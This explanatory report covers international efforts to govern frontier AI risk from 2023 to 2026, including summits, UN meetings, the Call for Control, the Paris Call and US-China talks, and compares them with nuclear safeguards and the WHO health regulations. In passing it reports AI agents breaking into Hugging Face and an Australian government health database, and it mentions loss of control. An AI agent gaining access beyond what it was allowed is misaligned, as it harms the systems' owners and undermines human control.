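The UN Secretary-General can raise a risk simply by talking about it. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he may also bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks could threaten international peace and security. But he has no vote and can't order a government to do anything. In September 2026, Secretary-General Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports. When he was asked whether the following week's gathering of leaders could serve as an AI summit, he said there was no time to prepare one.

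The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but only with nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. Calling a meeting is much easier, because the presidency passes to a different member each month and the president sets the programme. France used its turn to hold a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

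The General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. Its resolutions don't bind them, but it can create UN bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes how that worked for AI. In September 2024 an advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments committed to both at a summit the same month. The dialogue began a year later, which is quick for the UN but slow for a technology that changes within months.

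The G7 and G20 are groups of large economies that work by consensus and can't make law. The host strongly influences what they discuss. The G20 is more useful for AI because it includes the United States, China and India. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*.

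Any government can also host a summit and invite whomever it likes, including companies, which have no seat at the UN. But the next host may care about something else. A few leaders can act even faster by writing a text and publishing it with the names of those who agree. The text doesn't commit anyone who didn't sign, and it usually isn't legally binding on the signatories either.

A large meeting tends to produce weak promises because any participant can hold out for softer wording. A small group can agree on more, but may leave out the countries that matter most. For frontier AI, those are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

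### Why some risks win attention

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington about why some health and transport issues reached the top of the government's agenda while others did not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run largely independently. People notice a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists develop policies, sometimes years before anyone wants them. Politics changes, for example when a new party takes office. An issue can advance when all three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes soon.

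Suppose engineers have designed a flood barrier that no minister will pay for. After a flood, a new government looking for something to announce may decide to build it. If no design were ready, the government would probably announce an inquiry instead. For AI, Kingdon's account suggests asking whether workable proposals were ready when leaders began to worry.

In 1987, when more than 500,000 women were dying each year from pregnancy and childbirth, campaigners launched a worldwide effort to prevent these deaths. Nobody disputed that the problem was serious, but twenty years later it still received little money or political attention. In a 2007 Lancet paper, Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith grouped the possible reasons under four headings: the power of the people involved, the ideas they use to describe the issue, the political setting, and the nature of the problem, including how easily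 it can be measured. The campaigners had disagreed about which remedies to promote and had lacked reliable figures on deaths. Similar questions for AI are whether the people warning about it agree on the danger and the remedy, and whether they can measure if the danger is growing.

Nathan Sears, another political scientist, examined threats to humanity as a whole and found that great powers often fail to treat them as shared because each worries more about its rivals. In 1946, for example, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after an international system of control was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Neither trusted the other enough to go first, and the talks failed. Sears's work raises the question of whether the United States and China see AI as a danger to everyone or as a contest one of them has to win.

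### From the 2023 statement to Bletchley

The 2023 statement got a quick response. Within two weeks Guterres said that the alarm bells over AI were "deafening" and loudest from the people who had built it. Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In July Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI, where China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

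The statement helped put AI risk on the international agenda by giving politicians a sentence to quote and a list of respected people who stood behind it. Other events also contributed. ChatGPT had been on the market for six months, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement appeared.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, along with the European Union. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, though they did not mention extinction, and promised to study the risks together.

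### The summits lose interest in catastrophe

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on common thresholds before the next summit. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

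The next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, did not produce common thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement did too little to address national security.

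India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary measures and gave much of its space to spreading the benefits of AI. Little more than two years after the first summit, the summits no longer had "safety" in their titles, and the danger that had prompted the first was one subject among many.

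Researchers and campaigners tried to put AI risk back on the international agenda. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These would prohibit certain uses and behaviours in every country, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The call was much more specific than the 2023 statement because it set a deadline and asked for enforcement.

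Governments did little in response. Axios (2025) reported that policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke at a UN side event meant to encourage discussion of red lines, but no American official did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments still had no agreement on red lines.

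### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

A year after the red lines proposal, the leaders of Norway and Finland won support from many more governments. On 21 September 2026 they published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the title used on the Finnish president's website. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the first version, as did von der Leyen for the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported it.

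The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should publish safety procedures, test every frontier model before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when models pass agreed levels of capability.

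The third request resembles the red lines proposal, because states would have to agree in advance which abilities are dangerous. But the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" such an institution, and they set no date. Stanciuc noted on 22 September that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, spoke at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with a way to verify such commitments.

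French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next round on 9 November. The full text of the Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed it.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control. Developers said they would disclose known risks and make sure they could shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised to offer whistleblowers secure channels, and all sides promised to share information about serious incidents.

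Some of these promises are heavily qualified. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this commitment has little effect in a country that has no such standards. The French safety group CeSIA, which helped organise the red lines proposal, complained that the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

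| Text | Date | Supporters | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work towards common risk thresholds | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
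| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Voluntary measures and wider access | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control | September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Mandatory testing, incident reports, a possible institution | Absent at launch | Absent at launch |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, alerts | Absent at launch | Absent at launch |

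The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the only two that both the United States and China signed, required little of either country. The more demanding 2026 texts had fewer supporters than the New Delhi declaration. Even the Call for Control was backed by only about one in six UN members.

### What the United States and China will accept

The Trump administration objects in principle to international rules on AI. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Shang and Tan (2026) reported for Xinhua's Chinese service that he also said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX".

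At home, the administration prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies to binding rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes two executive actions on AI from the summer of 2026 as voluntary and focused on security and adoption. This approach is quicker than a treaty and lets the government work directly with the engineers who build the models. But it does not cover Chinese developers, and other countries have no say in it.

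China takes nearly the opposite position on international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It also wants to set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. China's absence from the 2026 calls is therefore harder to explain than America's. It may prefer forums it helps to run, or it may not want outside evaluators examining Chinese models.

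The US and China have nonetheless begun to deal with each other directly on AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for handling incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new contacts were important.

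The two governments announced the agreement in different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks cover only systems far more capable than people.

In November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safeguards, but does not explain what these would require.

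The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This seems broader than the understanding Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the earlier understanding was that humans should keep control of the decision, and an officer with seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved without having much control.

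The rivalry continued throughout. The United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). At the same gathering of Pacific leaders, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

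### Safety and access

Many poorer countries fear instead that they will miss out on the benefits of AI, and rules written by a few rich states could make that more likely. If every powerful model needed expensive tests before release, small developers might not be able to afford them. Strict limits on open-weight models could also take away systems that a university in a poor country can run without paying an American company.

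But poorer countries are also poorly equipped to cope if something goes wrong. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A hospital in a country without such a team may have nobody to call after an AI agent breaks into its records. Many governments also can't test the models their citizens use.

Some African governments have supported safety measures. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call early. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council not to wait for a collapse before preparing collective defences, but warned against both too much regulation and too little.

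The Call for Control tries to meet the concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". It does not say who would pay for the expertise it recommends for every region. Without that money, a poor country that signed could end up endorsing standards it had no means of checking.

### Warnings, incidents and rivalry

Expert warnings were enough to put AI risk on the agenda in 2023, when no AI system had yet caused a serious international incident, but they could not keep it there. Over the next two years, the focus of the summits shifted to investment and access, even though researchers kept issuing warnings and models kept improving.

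The clearest comparison is between September 2025 and September 2026, when prominent people asked for international limits on AI or oversight of it during the same week of the UN calendar. National leaders did not take up the 2025 red lines proposal as a group, but 20 countries signed the 2026 Call for Control at its launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two proposals. The leaders who signed the Call referred first to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and then to warnings from scientists and executives.

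Other incidents kept the subject in the news. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. He had signed the Call for Control two days earlier.

This suggests that incidents moved governments more than warnings did in 2026, but the two are hard to separate. That September, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. Guterres was responding to Amodei's proposal when he warned of a race to the bottom. Years of warnings also affected how people understood the incidents. Without those warnings, many politicians might have seen the attack on Hugging Face as ordinary hacking.

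Kingdon's account helps explain what governments promised. Incident reporting was ready because several governments had already made rules for it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York requires reports within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reports. Both 2026 calls and the US-Chinese agreement deal with incidents. Nobody had an equally well-tested plan for verifying limits on what AI systems can do, and governments promised much less on verification.

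The answer to Shiffman and Smith's question is mixed. The experts and company heads at the Security Council broadly agreed that the world needs better incident reporting, but they agreed less about the danger and the remedy. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned against "fear-based narratives" and wanted more open-source AI, although his company was the victim of the July attack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced his company from the calls to slow down. The field also has no agreed measure comparable to the number of women who die in childbirth. A count of serious incidents could become one if governments adopted a single definition, as Bengio asked.

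AI reached the international agenda despite the rivalry between the two leading powers, but that rivalry limits what they will promise. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Smaller countries cannot make up for that reluctance, however many of them take part. Rivalry can also encourage some kinds of cooperation. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, so both gain from a channel for alerting each other, even if they have very little trust. A limit on AI development is harder to agree on, because each would fear that the other was cheating.

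On Sears's account, then, AI is not yet a shared threat. Trump denies that it threatens humanity, and China calls for safety while complaining about American dominance. The incident channel shows that the United States and China can cooperate on a narrow danger without agreeing about the larger one.

### From extinction to incidents

As AI moved through these meetings, governments stopped using "extinction", the strongest word in the 2023 statement. Von der Leyen quoted it in September 2023, but two months later the Bletchley signatories wrote of "catastrophic" harm. The Paris statement of February 2025 had little on either extinction or catastrophic harm. When concern returned in 2026, the leaders who signed the Call for Control wrote about testing, incidents and human control. Guterres still spoke of an "existential" threat, but he was giving a warning that governments did not have to sign.

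The milder wording made agreement easier. A minister who thinks extinction from AI is absurd may still want to know when an AI agent breaks into a government database. The newer requests also give officials something specific to do. It is much easier to check whether a country has a law on incident reporting than whether it has made extinction risk a priority.

"Control" is also useful to diplomats because it can mean different things. The Paris Call describes loss of control as a danger that arises as models become more autonomous or pursue the wrong goals. Russia's deputy ambassador also supported human control of AI at the Security Council, but said each state should decide on it nationally. Governments can therefore agree on the word while disagreeing about whether any international body should have a role.

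The drawback is that the texts no longer convey how large the danger might be. A "serious incident" could be a stolen database or the first sign of a system that nobody can stop, and the two require very different amounts of money and urgency. The Call for Control and the Paris Call also drop the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and with it the suggestion that AI deserves a similar effort.

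Incident reporting also works best for dangers that start small. If AI failures worsen gradually, a good reporting system could give governments time to respond. To prevent a first failure too large to recover from, governments would need to agree beforehand on when a developer must stop. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to have a way to shut down their models, but the signatories did not agree on when a company would have to use it.

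## How nuclear war and pandemics became treaties, agencies and duties

Governments have been building treaties and agencies against nuclear weapons for eighty years, and rules against epidemics for even longer. A simple checklist makes the two efforts easier to compare. A town that wants to control fires needs to know how fires start, when to ring the bell, what builders must do, whether they have done it, and who will put the fire out. International dangers call for the same five functions:

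- shared evidence, which rival governments accept as accurate
- a trigger for alarm, meaning a rule agreed in advance about who declares an emergency and on what grounds
- binding duties on named parties
- checking, so that each party knows whether the others comply
- means to respond, such as money, vaccines, sanctions or a direct line to the other side

A gap in one function can make the others ineffective. Rules change little if nobody checks compliance, and warnings are not much use if nobody can respond.

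### From the plans of 1946 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. Two months later, American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for weapons. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding any other plant would be a clear warning, and nobody would have to guess what its owner intended.

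Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, with an added condition that no country could veto punishment for violations. The talks failed because the United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China had tested theirs by 1964.

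President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It carries out inspections and helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine. At first it could inspect only the plants and materials that a country had agreed to open to inspection, often as a condition of buying them abroad, so a country that built its own reactor could keep the inspectors out.

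In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Soviet leaders especially feared a West German bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

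The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

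The Non-Proliferation Treaty places very unequal duties on states with and without nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check states without them, for example by weighing the plutonium in a Japanese plant. But the treaty sets no date or number for disarmament, so nobody can show exactly when one of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes has broken its promise.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA's inspections and accounting rules are known as safeguards. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has a plant that handles plutonium:

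1. The government declares all its nuclear material to the agency and describes the plant's design.
2. The plant keeps accounts. If it starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left.
3. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare it with the accounts. If they find 117 kg, they have to look for the other 3 kg. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.
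4. If the government can't explain a serious gap, or blocks the inspectors, the agency's director general reports this to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can find that the country has broken its safeguards agreement.
5. The Board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, though any permanent member can veto them.

A gap of 3 kg doesn't prove theft, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Accounts alone can't do this at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its books could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, without anyone cheating. The agency uses the cameras and seals partly to make up for this uncertainty.

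Accounts also can't reveal material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 by drawing up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but the agency can't impose it on a country that refuses.

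### The record on the spread of weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its account of the programme. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s.

It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved. Countries that did not want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, so members might have built fewer bombs even if the treaty had no effect. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this self-selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. American protection and pressure also helped to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably helped, though alliances may have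 helped as much.

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, and samples taken by inspectors in 1992 indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States then froze North Korea's known plutonium production for several years. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections had worked, but the members of the Security Council could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme.

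Even when the Council does act, it can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The Board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the sites became public.

### The use of weapons

The safeguards deal with the spread of nuclear weapons, but no inspector can check whether a government intends to fire the weapons it already has. The main protection against their use is deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Deterrence requires every leader to be rational and well informed in a crisis, so governments have added two other kinds of protection.

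During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line to communicate faster.

The other is arms control, which limits the number and types of weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By 2025 it had an estimated 12,241, of which Russia and the United States held more than 90%, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow contributed to this drop of more than 80%. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases.

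Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. New START expired in February 2026. President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits in the meantime, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wants a new agreement that includes China, but no negotiations have begun.

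Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, pointed out that the same three countries, with France and Britain, had made that declaration in 2022 and had been holding formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. It wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, a commitment that others could at least try to verify.

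### A failed conference and a new panel

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally review it every five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 countries met for four weeks and failed in May 2026 to agree on a final document, the third review in a row to end without one. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The United States had insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards.

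The legal effect is smaller than that suggests, because every duty in the treaty remains in force and inspections don't depend on the conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should stop focusing on regional issues, since the 2015 and 2022 meetings also deadlocked over one. That might produce a document, but it would leave out the disputes members care about most.

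The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. A government that accepts inspections reveals where its nuclear plants are. If other countries bomb them anyway, governments elsewhere may conclude that openness offers little protection. The Global Challenges Foundation also reports that Russia's war in Ukraine has led some countries to reconsider whether to have their own nuclear weapons.

The United Nations says its last broad study of the effects of nuclear war dates from 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a panel of 21 scientists to examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, farming, public health and the world economy. The panel will report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office.

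France, Russia and Britain voted against the study, the United States abstained, and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. One reason for the opposition may be that an estimate of worldwide famine would make it harder for a nuclear power to present its weapons as a purely national matter.

### From cholera to SARS

Governments began to cooperate against epidemics largely because quarantine was bad for trade. Cholera spread across Europe in the early 1830s, and ports imposed their own rules on arriving ships. Twelve governments met in Paris in 1851 to negotiate common rules, but their experts disagreed about how cholera spread. Governments adopted the first lasting convention only in 1892, after Robert Koch had shown in the 1880s that a bacterium caused the disease.

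The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, replaced the various conventions in 1951 with a single set of rules, now called the International Health Regulations. By the end of the century, the Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new disease, SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002, China's government had no specific duty to report it and did not tell WHO until February 2003. In 2005 WHO's members extended the Regulations to any event that could spread disease across borders, and the new version took effect in 2007.

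### One alert, step by step

Suppose a hospital admits eleven people with severe pneumonia and can't find the cause. The amended Regulations set out the procedure that follows, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the amendments.

The hospital tells local health officials, who pass the report up to the national government. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If the disease were smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, they would have to notify WHO of even a single case. For an unknown disease, they use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which has four questions:

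1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. Eleven unexplained cases of severe pneumonia meet this test because they are serious and unusual, even if the government hasn't identified the virus and isn't sure that the disease will spread.

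WHO then offers to help investigate. At this stage it normally keeps the details from other governments to encourage honest reporting. If the government refuses help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, wording that the 2024 amendments strengthened from "may".

If the Director-General of WHO thinks there is an international emergency, he consults the affected country's government, which can't block the process by disagreeing. He also asks an Emergency Committee of experts for advice. The affected country nominates at least one of the experts and can argue its case before the committee, but it can't ask for a delay. The Director-General doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though most of the committee's members had opposed it.

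A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or keeping borders open to medical supplies. These recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The 2024 amendments left them non-binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms. The duty to notify is binding, but the Regulations contain no penalty for breaking it.

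### The pandemic emergency and the unfinished agreement

During COVID-19, many governments did little after WHO's formal declaration on 30 January 2020 and acted only when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. That word had no legal meaning in the Regulations. In 2024 WHO's members therefore added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one if a communicable disease meets four conditions:

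- It is spreading widely across several countries.
- It is overwhelming their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It needs rapid, coordinated international action.

A high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so he could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals were full. But the new alert level doesn't make his recommendations binding. WHO's members also rejected a proposal for an earlier alert, below the level of an international emergency, which might have been more useful in the first weeks of an outbreak.

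The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries. Eleven rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven did so because they first needed parliamentary approval, and were expected to join later. The other four, the United States, Italy, Israel and Argentina, seem to have had political objections, mainly about sovereignty.

WHO's members also adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. Governments can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products that come from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it. In December 2026 the annex was still unfinished, so ratification had not begun.

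The dispute over the annex goes back to around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu virus samples with WHO because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the Pandemic Agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that.

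Negotiators still had to decide what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said they had made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators now hope to put the Pandemic Agreement's annex to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), a year after the original target.

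### Choosing pathogens for research

WHO also sets priorities before an outbreak by listing the pathogens that most need research. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, a promising vaccine had existed for about a decade, but few companies expected to profit from finishing it. WHO published its first list of priority diseases in 2015.

Experts compare diseases by how easily they pass between people, how deadly they are, and whether drugs and vaccines already exist. Because of the last criterion, the list is not simply a ranking by danger. The 2018 list included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah virus and "Disease X", but not influenza, which already had vaccines and well-funded research. A ranking by where extra money would do the most good might also have left influenza out.

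In 2024 more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens for WHO, covering 28 families of viruses and a group of bacteria. They put more weight on whole families, because nobody can predict which member of a family will cause the next pandemic. They want researchers to study a few representative members closely, then adapt what they learn to a relative. This had worked with COVID-19, when Oxford scientists drew on their earlier vaccine research on MERS, a disease caused by a related virus. But the resulting list of priorities has no budget, and research funders can ignore it.

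### Late alarms and ignored ones

Scientists identified the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. WHO acted faster on COVID-19. Its office in China learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from the city health authority's website. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the authorities did not allow the genome's release until about a week later. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

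The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the WHO declared one. Governments then wasted more time, and the panel called February a lost month. If cases double every five days, an eight-day delay triples the size of an outbreak and a thirty-day delay multiplies it by 64. *Post Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) cites a WHO estimate that COVID-19 killed almost 15 million people.

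The Regulations also give a government little incentive to report an outbreak. Suppose reporting would cost a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent, there is a 70% chance that the outbreak dies out at no cost and a 30% chance that it spreads and costs the country $5 billion. Silence then costs the country $1.5 billion on average, less than reporting, although the rest of the world could lose far more. If other countries paid $1 billion towards the losses of any country that reported, reporting would cost this country $1 billion, less than silence.

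Governments tend to do the reverse. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. Penalties for late reporting might help, but they could also give officials another reason to hide an outbreak they had already failed to report. The amended Regulations contain no penalties, and their new implementation committee is "non-punitive" and exists to encourage cooperation.

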